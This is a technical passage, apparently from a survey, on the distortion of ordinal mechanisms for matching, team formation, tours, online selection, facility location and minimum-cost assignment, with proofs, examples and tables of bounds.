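No deterministic mechanism can do better than the greedy rule here. Take the same four lists, and suppose that w(a,b) is 1 and every other weight is almost 0. A mechanism that doesn't pair a with b then gets almost nothing, so any mechanism that does better than greedy must return {ab, cd}. But the lists are also consistent with w(c,d) being 0 and every other weight being 1, and then {ab, cd} has weight 1 while the best matching has weight 2.

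For randomised mechanisms, Anshelevich and Sekar prove a lower bound of 5/3 with eight agents. The example can be described by giving two agents a score of 2, two a score of 1 and four a score of 0. Everyone ranks the others by score. There are four possible weightings, s = 1 to 4. In weighting s, an edge has weight 1 if its two agents' scores add up to at least s, and weight 0 otherwise. The rankings are the same in all four.

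Each edge's total weight over the four weightings equals the sum of its two scores. For example, an edge whose scores add up to 3 has weight 1 in weightings 1, 2 and 3, so its total is 3. Any matching that includes all eight agents therefore has a total of 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 over the four weightings, and so does any random choice among such matchings. The best matchings for the four weightings have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 10. The mechanism therefore gets at most 6/10 of the optimum in at least one weighting.

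Anshelevich and Sekar conjecture that larger versions of this example raise the bound to 2, and the same counting argument confirms it. The larger version has two agents with each score from 1 to m, and 2m agents with score 0. Every matching has a total weight of m(m+1) over the 2m weightings. The optimal weights run from 2m down to 1 and add up to m(2m+1). The ratio is (2m+1)/(m+1), which is 5/3 for m = 2, 7/4 for m = 3, and approaches 2 as m grows. So without the triangle inequality, randomness gives no better guarantee than the greedy rule when the number of agents is large.

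### Honest lists

The greedy rule is truthful when it pairs everyone. The two agents in each pair it forms before matching agent i prefer each other to anyone else still available, including i, so those pairs form regardless of the list i submits. An honest list then gets i the best partner who remains.

The 1.6 algorithm is not truthful, because it stops the greedy rule early. A student who would end up in the bottom group can gain by falsely ranking first a classmate who ranks them first, since the greedy rule may then pair the two. Anshelevich and Sekar (2016), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Matching and Clustering in an Ordinal World*, give a simpler, truthful rule. It returns the full greedy matching with probability 3/7 and a random matching with probability 4/7. Both methods are truthful, so the mixture is too, even for a student who knows in advance which one the rule will use.

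The distortion of this mixture is about 1.76. Let x be the weight of the lighter half of the greedy edges, as a fraction of OPT. The charging argument shows that the heavier half weighs at least OPT/2, so the greedy matching weighs at least (1/2 + x)·OPT. For x up to 1/8, the random matching has an expected weight of at least (5/8 − x + 2x²)·OPT. When x is small, the greedy matching may be close to its worst case, but the random matching has a guarantee of nearly 5/8. The mixture's guarantee is lowest at x = 1/16, where it is about 0.567·OPT.

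### Two separate sides

All these results assume that any two agents can be partners. In many markets the agents form two sides, such as job applicants and employers, and each pair must have one member from each side. Anshelevich and Zhu (2017), in *Tradeoffs Between Information and Ordinal Approximation for Bipartite Matching*, show that random pairing then has distortion 3. A detour from applicant x to employer y now has to pass through another employer y′ and another applicant x′:

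w(x,y) ≤ w(x,y′) + w(x′,y′) + w(x′,y).

If we average the inequality over all x′ and y′ and sum over the best matching, each of the three terms on the right equals the expected weight of a random matching. OPT is therefore at most three times that weight.

Distortion falls as the mechanism gets more information about the order of the weights. Random serial dictatorship, which uses only the applicants' lists, has a distortion of at most 1 + √2, about 2.41. With lists from both sides, a distortion of 1.8 is possible. With a ranking of all the edges by weight, including edges that have no agent in common, the distortion falls to 5/4. More of the loss in this setting therefore comes from having only each agent's own comparisons than from lacking the numerical weights.

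### The gap between 1.25 and 1.6

For matching within a single group, the best possible distortion lies between 1.25 and 1.6 for randomised mechanisms and between 1.5 and 2 for deterministic ones. *An Ordinal Approach to Approximation Algorithms* (Anshelevich and Sekar, 2018) gives the 1.6 upper bound and both lower bounds. The 2021 survey by Anshelevich and colleagues still lists upper bounds of 1.6 and 2, and no improvement seems to have appeared by November 2026. Anshelevich and Sekar expect that a deterministic mechanism with a distortion below 2 would require new techniques. Such a mechanism would also immediately improve the deterministic mechanisms they build from matchings for other problems, such as dividing a class into larger teams.

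## Teams, dense groups, tours and online selection, 2016 to 2019

A teacher who can pair students using only their rankings can also use the pairs to split the class into teams of equal size, choose a group of k students for a competition (the *densest k-subgraph* problem), or seat everyone around one large table. The seating is a *tour*, a closed route that visits each agent once. The aim is to maximize the total weight between all teammates, between all members of the group, or between neighbours at the table. As before, the weights are hidden and obey the triangle inequality.

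All three problems are NP-hard, so no known fast algorithm finds the optimum, even with access to every weight. Part of the loss therefore comes from limited computing time rather than missing information. Anshelevich and Sekar show that a matching with distortion α leads to a distortion of 2α for teams and for the densest group, and about (4/3)α for the tour.

### From pairs to teams

Let each team have c members, where c is even. The rule takes a matching M and assigns its pairs to teams arbitrarily, keeping each pair together. The bound follows from two inequalities.

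The teams' total weight is at least (c/2)·w(M), where w(M) is the weight of the matching. Take a pair (x,y) in some team. For every member z of that team,

w(x,y) ≤ w(x,z) + w(z,y).

We sum this inequality over all c members z and then over the team's pairs. Each member belongs to exactly one pair, so the right-hand side becomes the sum of every member's weights to all teammates, which counts each edge in the team twice. Hence c times the weight of the pairs is at most twice the weight of the team.

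The best possible teams have total weight at most (c − 1)·α·w(M). The edges inside a team of c can be split into c − 1 matchings, as a league of c players can schedule every pairing in c − 1 rounds. Each of these matchings weighs at most as much as the team's best matching. The best matchings of all the teams together form a matching of the whole class, which weighs at most α·w(M).

Dividing the two bounds gives a distortion of at most 2α(c − 1)/c, which is below 2α. With the 1.6 algorithm, the distortion is below 3.2.

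Splitting the class into teams at random, without using the rankings, has a better guarantee for large teams. Two students end up in the same team with probability (c − 1)/(n − 1), so the expected weight is (c − 1)S/(n − 1), where S is the total weight of all edges in the class. Applying the detour argument for random pairing to every edge inside the best teams shows that OPT is at most 2(c − 1)S/n, so the distortion is below 2. Anshelevich and Sekar prove this in their 2016 paper on truthful mechanisms, and 2 is also the best factor they cite for algorithms that have access to the weights.

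### Dense groups and tours

To choose a group of k students, the teacher runs the greedy rule until it has k/2 pairs and takes their members. The proof for teams also applies to a single team, so the distortion is 2α, where α is the distortion for choosing the best k/2 pairs. Here α is 2 rather than 1.6, so the distortion for the group is 4. If the group may have βk members, for β up to 2, the distortion falls to 4/β² relative to the best group of k. Fourteen students chosen this way have at least about half the weight of the best group of ten, and twenty students have at least as much weight as the best ten.

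For a tour, suppose that n is even. Taking every other edge of the best tour gives one matching, and the remaining edges give another, so the tour weighs at most twice as much as the best matching. To build a tour from a matching M, start with a random pair and let x be the student at the end of the row. For the next pair (y,z), seat whichever of the two x prefers beside x, and the other one after that. Since

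w(y,z) ≤ w(y,x) + w(x,z),

the new link between x and the preferred student weighs at least half as much as the pair (y,z). The links therefore add about half of w(M), apart from a loss for the starting pair that vanishes in large classes. The finished tour weighs about 1.5·w(M), which is at least 3/(4α) of the optimum.

The 1.6-approximate matching algorithm then gives a distortion of about 2.13, which Anshelevich and Sekar round up to 2.14. With the greedy matching, the same construction gives 8/3, about 2.67. Their summary table lists 3.2 for a deterministic tour, which doesn't agree with their theorem.

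The 2016 paper lowers the tour's distortion to 32/17, about 1.88, by adapting the coin toss between Keep and Split. Let W be the total weight of the edges among the third of the class that the greedy rule leaves over. In a large class, one tour has an expected weight of at least (3/8)·OPT + 6W/n and the other at least (11/16)·OPT − 6W/n. W is unknown, but it cancels when the two bounds are averaged, as β did for matchings.

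| Problem | Ordinal, built from a matching | Best ordinal factor by 2016 | Ordinal and truthful | Weights known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.76 | 1 |
| Equal teams | 3.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Densest group of k | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Tour | 2.14 | 1.88 | 2 | 8/7 |

The last column contains the best factors that Anshelevich and Sekar cite for fast algorithms.

### Where truthfulness costs something

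A student's benefit is the total weight of their edges to teammates or neighbours. A random split into teams is truthful because it ignores the students' preference lists, so requiring truthfulness does not worsen the distortion. The same holds when the teacher needs only k pairs, where random serial dictatorship, with classmates in place of items, is truthful and has distortion 2.

The greedy rule for dense groups is not truthful. Suppose the teacher needs four of six students, a to f. Student a ranks b, c and d highest, in that order. Student b ranks a first and d second, c ranks a first, d ranks b first, and e and f rank each other first. When several pairs are undominated, the rule takes pairs containing a or b before the others. With honest lists it takes {a,b} and then {e,f}. If a falsely ranks c first, the rule takes {a,c} and then {b,d}, so a is grouped with all three favourites instead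 of only b.

Anshelevich and Sekar's truthful mechanism adds two students per round and works for groups of up to half the class:

1. Choose two available students at random, an anchor a and another student x.
2. Find b, the student a likes best among the other available students.
3. Toss a fair coin. On heads, a and x join the group. On tails, b and x join, and a is out for good.

The anchor's list affects the outcome only when the anchor is out, so nobody gains by lying. For k = 2, the expected weight is (w(a,x) + w(b,x))/2, which is at least w(a,b)/2. If b is a's favourite in the whole class, w(a,b) is at least half of the heaviest edge, so the mechanism gets at least a quarter of the optimum. If x is the favourite, w(a,x) alone gives the same bound. For larger groups, induction over the rounds gives a distortion of 6.

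The truthful tour starts by seating two random students side by side. The student at the end of the row then chooses a favourite among those not yet seated, who takes the next seat and makes the next choice. When each student chooses, their neighbour on the other side is already fixed, so they do best by naming their true favourite.

To compare this with the best tour, let v be the student who sat down earlier on any given edge of the best tour. The other student was still available when v chose, so v's choice weighs at least as much as this edge. Each v accounts for at most two edges of the best tour, which gives a factor of 2. The student who sat down first never chose, so the argument does not cover their edges, but that student is random, so those edges make up only 2/n of the best tour on average.

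Anshelevich and Sekar do not prove that truthful mechanisms must have worse approximation factors than non-truthful ones. The gaps between 1.6 and 1.76, 4 and 6, and 1.88 and 2 are between known mechanisms, and better truthful mechanisms might close them.

### Without a metric or normalisation

The argument for the truthful tour doesn't use the triangle inequality. In *Utilitarians Without Utilities*, Abramowitz and Anshelevich (2017) study which other problems allow a guarantee for arbitrary non-negative weights. Their greedy rule repeatedly adds an undominated edge among those the constraints still allow.

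| Edges to choose | Ordinal greedy rule | Best known with weights |
|---|---|---|
| At most b partners for each agent | 2 | 1 |
| A tour | 2 | 9/7 |
| A spanning tree, which connects everyone without a cycle | 2 | 1 |
| A planar network, which one can draw without crossings | 4 | 72/25 |

A more general result covers problems that limit each agent to b links and each connected group to a certain size. Any other constraints must only exclude links between agents who are already connected. The distortion is then at most b + 1. Without the size limit, it is at most d + 1, where d is at least 1 and no set of agents in a solution has more than d times as many links as members. Trees have d = 1 and planar networks have d = 3.

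The factor of 2 for spanning trees has a short proof. Suppose that every link is worth 0 or 1, and that the rule rejects a link (u,v) worth 1. Then u and v are already connected, so each of them has a chosen link. When the rule chose u's first link, (u,v) was still available, so u's first link is worth at least as much, namely 1. The same holds for v. Everyone who could have a link worth 1 therefore gets one. If there are m such people, the rule has chosen at least m/2 links worth 1, because each link joins two people. The best tree has at most m − 1 links worth 1, so the ratio is below 2.

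Other weights reduce to this case. If the weights are whole numbers, each threshold t = 1, 2, 3, ... gives a version of the problem in which a link counts as 1 if it is worth at least t and as 0 otherwise. Undominated links stay undominated, so the factor of 2 holds for every t, and summing the counts over all t gives the original weights. Abramowitz and Anshelevich prove that the greedy rule's worst case has weights of 0 and 1 for all the problems they study.

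With full information, greedily adding the heaviest link that creates no cycle gives the best tree. Four people's lists are not enough to do the same:

- p: q, r, s
- q: p, s, r
- r: s, p, q
- s: r, q, p

The links pq and rs are worth 1. One other link, either pr or qs, is also worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. Both possibilities fit the lists. A mechanism that picks the wrong one gets a tree worth 2 instead of 3. The lists can't prevent this, because pr and qs have no person in common and so nobody's list compares them.

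### What a global order adds

Ranking all the links by weight would be enough to find an optimal spanning tree, even without the weights themselves, because the sets of links without cycles are the independent sets of a *matroid*. A matroid is a finite set with a rule that determines which of its subsets are independent. The empty set is independent, and so is every subset of an independent set. If A and B are independent and B has more elements, then A remains independent after adding some element of B that is not already in A. An independent set that is not contained in a larger one is a *basis*, and all bases have the same size. For the links, the bases are the spanning trees.

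The greedy algorithm finds a maximum-weight basis of a matroid by going through the elements from heaviest to lightest and keeping each one that leaves the kept set independent. Call the kept elements g₁, g₂, … in that order, and let h₁, h₂, … be any other basis, also from heaviest to lightest. Suppose some hᵢ were heavier than gᵢ. By the exchange property, one of h₁, …, hᵢ could be added to g₁, …, gᵢ₋₁ with the set still independent. This element is heavier than gᵢ, so the algorithm would have reached it earlier and kept it, a contradiction, so each gᵢ weighs at least as much as hᵢ. The algorithm uses only the order of the weights, so its basis is optimal for all weights that fit the order, and its distortion is 1.

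The matchings in a graph do not generally form a matroid. Suppose applicants 1 and 2 are to fill posts X and Y, and the edges from heaviest to lightest are 2X, 1X, 2Y and 1Y. If the weights are 3, 2, 2 and 0, the best matching is 1X with 2Y, which is worth 4, while 2X with 1Y is worth 3. If the weights are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the best is 2X with 1Y, worth 4 against 2. Both sets of weights fit the same order, so an algorithm that knows only the order of all the edges cannot guarantee the best matching.

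In a paper on random serial dictatorship and two-sided lists, whose journal version appeared in 2019, Anshelevich and Zhu study the size of this loss for two separate sides of N agents. They also consider cases where agents rank only their top choices, or where the mechanism has only the order of the heaviest edges. Their mechanisms use the available rankings and make the remaining choices at random. The table shows the resulting distortions under the triangle inequality.

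| Share of the ranking available | Applicants' lists only | Lists from both sides | Order of all edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top quarter | 2.85 | 2.75 | 2.53 |
| Top half | 2.71 | 2.5 | 2.09 |
| Top three quarters | 2.56 | 1.8 | 1.67 |
| All | 2.41 | 1.8 | 1.67 |

The paper's introduction gives 5/4 for a global order, but its theorem and proof give 5/3, which is the 1.67 in the table. By these bounds, a global order is only slightly better than both sides' lists, and much of the loss remains.

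The paper also considers the case where the heaviest edge weighs at most β times as much as the lightest, which gives limited information about the strength of preferences and might hold for houses in a reasonable market. Random serial dictatorship then has a distortion of at most √(β − 3/4) + 1/2, even without the triangle inequality. For β = 7 this is 3, whereas a random matching can lose a factor close to 7. Other work asks agents directly how strong their preferences are. Ma, Menon and Larson (2020), in *Improving Welfare in One-sided Matching using Simple Threshold Queries*, use simple threshold questions when assigning items. Zhu (2020), in *Matching, social welfare and ordinal approximation*, finds that a small amount of information about strength greatly reduces distortion in voting.

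### Candidates who arrive one at a time

Every mechanism so far has all its rankings at the start. In the *secretary problem*, a firm interviews n candidates in random order and must hire or reject each one on the spot. The best rule rejects the first n/e candidates, about 37%, and then hires the first who is better than everyone before. It hires the best candidate with probability about 1/e, using only comparisons between candidates. *Combinatorial Secretary Problems with Ordinal Information* (Hoefer and Kodric, 2017) extends this to choosing many elements.

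In the online matching problem, a firm has a fixed set of posts, and n applicants arrive in random order. The algorithm receives a ranking by weight of all edges between the posts and the applicants so far, but not the weights themselves. The weights need not satisfy the triangle inequality.

1. Reject the first n/e applicants, but remember their edges.
2. When a later applicant arrives, compute the greedy matching between all the posts and all the applicants so far, including those already rejected.
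3. If this matching gives the newcomer a post that is still free, fill it. Otherwise, reject the newcomer.

The expected total is at least about OPT/(2e), an approximation factor of about 5.44. The greedy matching of the first ℓ applicants is worth at least (ℓ/n)·OPT/2 on average. The ℓ-th applicant is equally likely to be any of these ℓ, so their edge in the matching is worth at least OPT/(2n) on average. At each earlier step k, the post on that edge went to the k-th applicant with probability at most 1/k, so it is still free with probability at least about n/(eℓ). The ℓ-th applicant therefore adds at least about OPT/(2eℓ) on average, and these contributions add up to about OPT/(2e) because the sum of 1/ℓ from n/e to n is about 1.

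An algorithm that sees the weights can compute a maximum-weight matching at each step instead of a greedy one, and achieves a factor of e, the best possible. With comparisons alone, the method uses greedy matching, which loses its usual factor of 2. When any two agents can be partners and all of them arrive one by one, Hoefer and Kodric achieve a factor of 8.78.

Comparisons are enough to find the best basis of a matroid, and many existing online algorithms for matroids work without weights. Hoefer and Kodric list a factor of 2e for choosing a set of links that contains no cycle, and constant factors for several other classes. For general matroids, the best factors they cite are of order (log r)² with comparisons and log log r with weights, where r is the size of a basis.

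One popular technique fails without weights. An algorithm that sees the weights in a sample can set a cut-off at some fraction of the largest and accept every later element above it that keeps the set independent, which gives a factor of order log r. Without weights, the cut-off has to be a position in the order, which doesn't show where the valuable elements end. If the cut-off is too high, the algorithm misses valuable elements, and if it is too low, worthless ones take their places. Hoefer and Kodric prove that every algorithm that chooses a position without using the matroid's structure loses a factor of at least order √n/log n, even if it knows the full order in advance.

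## Placing one facility, 2016 to 2026

A town must choose a site for its only library. Each of its n residents (the agents) ranks the possible sites from nearest to farthest, and the aim is to keep their total distance to the chosen site small. This is a spatial election with sites as candidates and agents as voters, and much of the literature describes it that way.

### The median on a line

Suppose that all the agents live along one street and the library may stand anywhere on it. With an odd number of agents, the best place is the home of the median agent, who has as many agents to the left as to the right. To see this, pair the leftmost agent with the rightmost, the second from the left with the second from the right, and so on. Together, the two members of a pair travel at least the distance between their homes, and exactly that distance if the library stands between them. The median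 agent's home lies between the members of every pair, and the median agent doesn't travel.

Finding this place requires only the order of the agents along the street. The rule is also truthful. An agent to the left of the median can change the outcome only by claiming to live to the right of it, which moves the library farther away.

Usually, though, a town can build only on certain plots. Suppose there are two sites, at 0 and 2, with half of the agents at 1 and half at 2. The agents at 1 are equally far from both sites and rank the site at 0 first. The average distance is 3/2 to the site at 0 and 1/2 to the site at 2, so choosing 0 gives three times the optimal distance. The rankings would be the same if half of the agents were at 0 and half at 1, and then choosing 2 would give three times the optimal distance. Every deterministic ordinal mechanism therefore has distortion at least 3, even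 if the sites' locations are known, since only the agents' positions differ between the two cases. In this example, as with two agents and two items, a fair coin lowers the ratio to 2, and no randomised mechanism can guarantee less.

On a line, a version of the median rule achieves distortion 3. Every agent votes for the nearest site, and the mechanism takes the median vote, w. Suppose the best site, o, lies to the right of w. At least half of the agents voted for w or a site farther left, so they prefer w to o and each lives at least d(w,o)/2 from o. OPT, the total distance to o, is therefore at least n·d(w,o)/4. Choosing w instead of o adds no distance for these agents and at most d(w,o) for each of the others. The added distance is at most n·d(w,o)/2, which is at most 2·OPT, so the total is at most 3·OPT.

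### A distortion of 3 in every metric

The same proof works in any metric if, for every other site, at least half of the agents prefer w to it. In metrics other than the line, such a site may not exist. If three agents rank the sites A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer C to A, two prefer A to B, and two prefer B to C. If only a third of the agents prefer the chosen site to the optimal one, the calculation gives a bound of 5 instead of 3.

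Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, recounts how researchers closed this gap. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl had a rule with distortion 5 in 2015. Munagala and Wang lowered the bound to 2 + √5, about 4.24, in 2019, and Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah reached 3 a year later. In 2022 Kizilkaya and Kempe found a much simpler rule with the same guarantee, Plurality Veto:

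1. Each site gets one point for every agent who ranks it first.
2. One after another, in any order, the agents each remove a point from the site they like least among those that still have points.
3. The site that loses the last point wins.

Two of five agents rank the sites A, C, B; two rank them B, C, A; and one ranks them C, A, B. A and B start with two points each, and C starts with one. The first pair removes both of B's points, the second pair removes both of A's, and C wins although only one agent ranked it first.

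The proof of the 3 takes a few lines. There are as many points as agents, so every agent v removes exactly one point, which some agent u gave to u's favourite site, top(u). The winner c still has a point at that moment, so v likes c at least as much as top(u). If o is the best site, then

d(v,c) ≤ d(v,top(u)) ≤ d(v,o) + d(o,u) + d(u,top(u)) ≤ d(v,o) + 2·d(u,o).

The last step holds because u is at least as close to top(u) as to o. Each agent appears once as v and once as u, so adding the inequalities gives a total of at most 3·OPT. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, call such a pairing of the agents a certificate for c.

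### What a lottery gains

The simplest randomised rule is *random dictatorship*, which builds at the favourite site of a random agent u. The inequality above bounds the distance from every other agent v to this site, since that part of the argument doesn't depend on c. Agent u's own distance is at most d(u,o). Averaging over u gives a distortion of at most 3 − 2/n. The rule reaches this bound when n − 1 agents are at one site and the last agent is halfway to another, at distance 1 from both, and votes for the other site. With probability 1/n the rule then picks that other site, where the total distance is 2n − 1 instead of the optimal 1.

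For years, no known randomised rule had distortion below 3 by a constant. Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu found the first, with distortion 2.753. In 2026, papers by Frank and by Ye lowered the upper bound to 5/2, a paper by Shah then lowered it to 2.1441, and *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 2.1248. Charikar and Ramakrishnan had already raised the lower bound from 2 to 2.1126.

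The recent rules build on a game in which two planners each name a site and score the share of agents who prefer their site to the other's. An optimal way to randomise in this game is a *maximal lottery*. On average, at most half of the agents prefer any given site to one drawn from this lottery. Building at the drawn site has distortion 3, which is no better than a deterministic rule can achieve.

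In a *stable 2-lottery*, at most a third of the agents, on average, prefer any given site to both of two independent draws. The mechanism still builds at a single draw, but the distortion is now 7/3. It only needs to know how many agents rank each set of three sites in each possible order, and Cai and colleagues prove that no rule limited to this information does better. Comparing each site with three draws instead of two also gives 7/3, while four draws give about 2.38.

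To go below 7/3, the paper replaces the number of draws with a function g. An agent who prefers a site to a share t of the lottery contributes g(t) to that site's score, so two draws correspond to g(t) = t². A suitable g lowers the distortion to 2.1248. The best distortion any rule in this family can achieve is about 2.12466. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this value and proved it to within 0.00001 in the proof checker Lean, after GPT-5.6 Sol had produced the first bounds for stable lotteries. The optimum over all randomised rules therefore lies between 2.1126 and 2.1247. Cai and colleagues doubt that a natural rule will match the lower bound, since that bound comes from one very particular election.

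These lotteries may give some probability to sites that most agents find unacceptable, and they are hard to explain to the public. Seddighin and Seddighin show that a lottery over two sites can always guarantee a distortion below 3. The improvement is a constant so small that one has to take the logarithm of its reciprocal more than 4,000 times in a row to bring it down to 1. No lottery over two sites can guarantee a distortion below 7/3.

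The bound is much better if one site b is the favourite of many agents. Suppose half of the agents rank b first. The mechanism builds at b with probability 2/3, and otherwise at a site a chosen by a modified Plurality Veto. In this version, each agent in the other half gives two points to its favourite site, and b's supporters give none. Let OPT = α + β, where α is the part contributed by b's supporters and β is the rest.

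- Each supporter of b lives at least d(b,o)/2 from o, so (n/2)·d(b,o) is at most 2α. Only the other half can be worse off with b than with o, each by at most d(b,o), so b costs at most OPT + 2α.
- In the proof for Plurality Veto, each agent outside b's supporters now appears twice as u, and the supporters never do. Site a therefore costs at most OPT + 4β.

The expected extra cost is at most (2/3)·2α + (1/3)·4β, which is (4/3)·OPT, so the distortion is at most 7/3. If only a quarter of the agents rank b first, the same method gives a bound of 2.85.

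### Truthful rules

Plurality Veto is not truthful. When agents can have any ranking of three or more sites, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a deterministic truthful rule under which every site can win must always choose the same agent's favorite site. If that agent lives halfway between two sites and everyone else lives at the one the agent doesn't choose, the total distance is 2n − 1 times the optimum. A rule under which some site can never win does even worse, because everyone may live at that site.

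On a line, only some rankings are possible, and requiring truthfulness worsens the approximation ratio much less. Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2015), in *On Voting and Facility Location*, determine the best ratios on the line exactly, comparing mechanisms that receive each agent's favourite site, full ranking or exact position.

| What the mechanism learns | Truthful, deterministic | Truthful, randomised | Not truthful, deterministic | Not truthful, randomised |
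|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite site | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Full ranking | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Exact position | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On a line, then, either restriction alone worsens the worst case as much as both together. If the mechanism has to be truthful, knowing the agents' exact positions doesn't improve the worst case. This is because, with two sites, an agent who prefers the left one would report whichever position makes that site most likely to be chosen. A truthful mechanism therefore has to treat all positions nearer to the left site alike, so it can use only the votes.

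Choosing the median vote achieves the factor of 3. To achieve the randomised factor of 2, Feldman and colleagues devised the *spike mechanism*, which orders the votes from left to right and picks one at random, with the highest probability near the middle. If t of the n votes, at most half, are for a given site or sites to its left, the mechanism chooses one of these sites with probability t/(2(n − t)). The same formula applies when counting from the right. For example, if four sites from left to right receive 20%, 20%, 30% and 30% of the votes, they win with probabilities of about 12.5%, 20.8%, 45.2% and 21.4%.

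The formula comes from the worst case for two sites. Suppose t agents live halfway between the sites and vote for the left one, while the other n − t live at the right one. If half the gap is one unit, the total distance is t for the right site and t + 2(n − t) for the left. Spike picks the left site with probability t/(2(n − t)), which adds t to the expected total and makes it 2·OPT for every t up to n/2. Random dictatorship picks the left site with probability t/n, almost twice as often when t is small, and its ratio approaches 3. The median vote has a ratio of 3 when t is exactly n/2, because it may then pick the left site for certain. Spike is truthful because it attaches its probabilities to places in the order of votes, and an agent who misreports can only move the vote in any given place farther from their own location.

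In general metrics, random dictatorship is still truthful and has a distortion of at most 3. Feldman and colleagues prove that truthful rules that use only votes cannot do much better. In one example, three sites X, Y and Z are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with one agent at each. Some site, say Z, wins with probability at least 1/3. An agent halfway between X and Y could honestly vote for either, so a truthful rule must give that agent the same expected distance in both cases. X and Y are equally far from the agent and Z is farther, so the probability of Z cannot change when the vote for Y becomes a vote for X. So Z still wins with probability at least 1/3 when the votes are X, X and Z. But these votes also fit two agents at X and one halfway between X and Z. If half the side of the triangle is the unit, the total distance is 1 to X and 5 to Z, so the distortion is at least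 1 + 4/3 = 7/3. In d dimensions, with d + 1 sites, the same argument gives a lower bound of 3 − 2/(d + 1), which approaches 3 as d grows. Feldman and colleagues also prove a lower bound of 7/3 in the plane for truthful rules that use full rankings.

### Districts that each propose a site

Large organisations often choose in two stages, as in a national election decided state by state. In *Approximate mechanism design for distributed facility location*, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2020) study agents on a line who belong to districts of equal size. Each district proposes one site using only its own members' reports, and the mechanism then chooses among the proposals.

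Under the district-median rule, each district proposes the site nearest to its median agent, and the mechanism chooses the median proposal. The rule is truthful, has a distortion of 7, and needs only the rankings and the order of the agents along the line.

An example with sites at 0 and 2 and two districts of 100 agents shows where the 7 comes from. The rule breaks ties to the left.

| | Agents' positions | Proposal | Total distance to 0 | Total distance to 2 |
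|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 50 just left of 1, 50 at 2 | 0 | about 150 | about 50 |
| District 2 | 100 at 2 | 2 | 200 | 0 |
| Both | | 0 wins | about 350 | about 50 |

District 1 loses the usual factor of 3 because half of its members barely prefer the site at 0. The second stage then does not use the information that everyone in District 2 lives at the other site. Only a quarter of the 200 agents prefer the winner, so a single vote of all of them would have chosen the site at 2.

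The proof that the ratio is never larger is similar. Suppose a district proposes z, but the best site overall is o. In the worst case, all its members live between z and o, and at least half of them are nearer to z. Their average distance is then at least d(z,o)/4 to o and at most 3/4 of d(z,o) to z. When the winner w is the leftmost proposal, at least half of the districts proposed it, so there is at most one other district for each of these. Members of the other districts each travel at most d(w,o) plus their own distance to o to reach w. Their own distance to o also counts in the total for o, so leaving it out of both totals cannot lower the bound. The ratio is therefore at most (3/4 + 1)/(1/4) = 7.

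No ordinal mechanism, truthful or not, can do better. If a district whose members are evenly split between the two sites proposes 0, the example above gives a ratio of 7, or its mirror image does if the mechanism breaks ties to the right. If the district proposes 2, the bound comes from an instance where each split district has 50 members at 0 and 50 just right of 1, which fits the same rankings. The instance also has districts whose members all live at 0, one fewer than the number of split districts. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris prove by induction that a mechanism with distortion below 7 would have to follow the majority of districts and choose 2. For each pair of one split district and one district at 0, choosing 2 costs about 150 + 200 = 350 and choosing 0 costs about 50, so the ratio approaches 7 as the number of districts grows. The bound of 7 also holds for truthful mechanisms that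 collect exact positions, because with two sites truthfulness forces each district's choice to depend only on its members' rankings.

If the mechanism may use exact positions and need not be truthful, each district can propose the site that minimizes its members' total distance. The members' average distance to o is then at least d(z,o)/2, and the bound becomes (1/2 + 1)/(1/2) = 3, which is the best possible. If the facility can go anywhere on the line, the best site for a district is its median agent's home, so choosing the median of the district medians is truthful and has distortion 3. For mechanisms that need not be truthful, the best possible distortion in that setting lies between 2 and 3, and Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris conjecture that it is 2.

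In *Tight Bounds on the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting*, Abam, Kareshki and colleagues (2025) study voting in general metrics where each group of voters chooses a representative. They nearly determine the best possible distortion for four objectives, each of which takes the average or largest cost within each group, then the average or largest of those values across groups.

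## Minimum-cost matching by taking turns, 2016

A town that builds one library can use residents' rankings alone to keep the total distance within 3 times the minimum. Assigning school places is harder because each place takes only one pupil, so a pupil who takes a place may force another to travel across town. *Truthful Facility Assignment with Resource Augmentation* (Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to bound the loss in total distance when n agents receive one item each. It studied random serial dictatorship (RSD), in which agents take turns choosing in a random order, and serial dictatorship, in which the order is fixed.

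### Why short distances are harder than long ones

On average, a random matching achieves at least a third of the maximum total distance. When the goal is to minimise total distance, there is no limit to how many times worse than the best matching it can be, because the minimum may be zero. Anshelevich and Zhu therefore describe maximisation as far easier.

If a matching with total distance zero exists, a mechanism with finite distortion must return such a matching with certainty. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that this rules out the lotteries that help when agents have values, such as the one that sometimes denies the first agent their favourite item.

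The proof for greedy pairing also fails when the aim is to minimize cost. When the aim is a large total weight, each greedy pair weighs at least as much as any pair it blocks, so the mechanism has already gained something comparable to what it loses. With costs, one agent's short trip can block another agent, and the short trip does not limit how far the other must then travel. Only the triangle inequality limits that distance, and the limit can double with every choice.

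### A cascade on a line

Charikar and colleagues illustrate the worst case with four agents on a line, at positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. The items are at 2, 4, 8 and −ε, where ε is a tiny distance. The best matching gives the agent at 1 the item at −ε and each of the others the item at their own position, for a total of 1 + ε. If the agents choose from left to right, the first three take the items at 2, 4 and 8, and the agent at 8 is left with the item at −ε, for a total of 15 + ε.

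| Agent at | Nearest free item | Distance | Distance to the item at −ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + ε |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 + ε |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 + ε |
| 8 | −ε | 8 + ε | 8 + ε |

Each of the first three agents takes an item on the right that is slightly nearer than the one at −ε, but that the next agent needed. The last agent is left with the item at −ε. The total is 15 + ε, about 15 times the optimum. With n agents at 1, 2, 4, ..., 2^(n−1), the total is about 2^n − 1. For 20 agents that is more than a million times the optimum.

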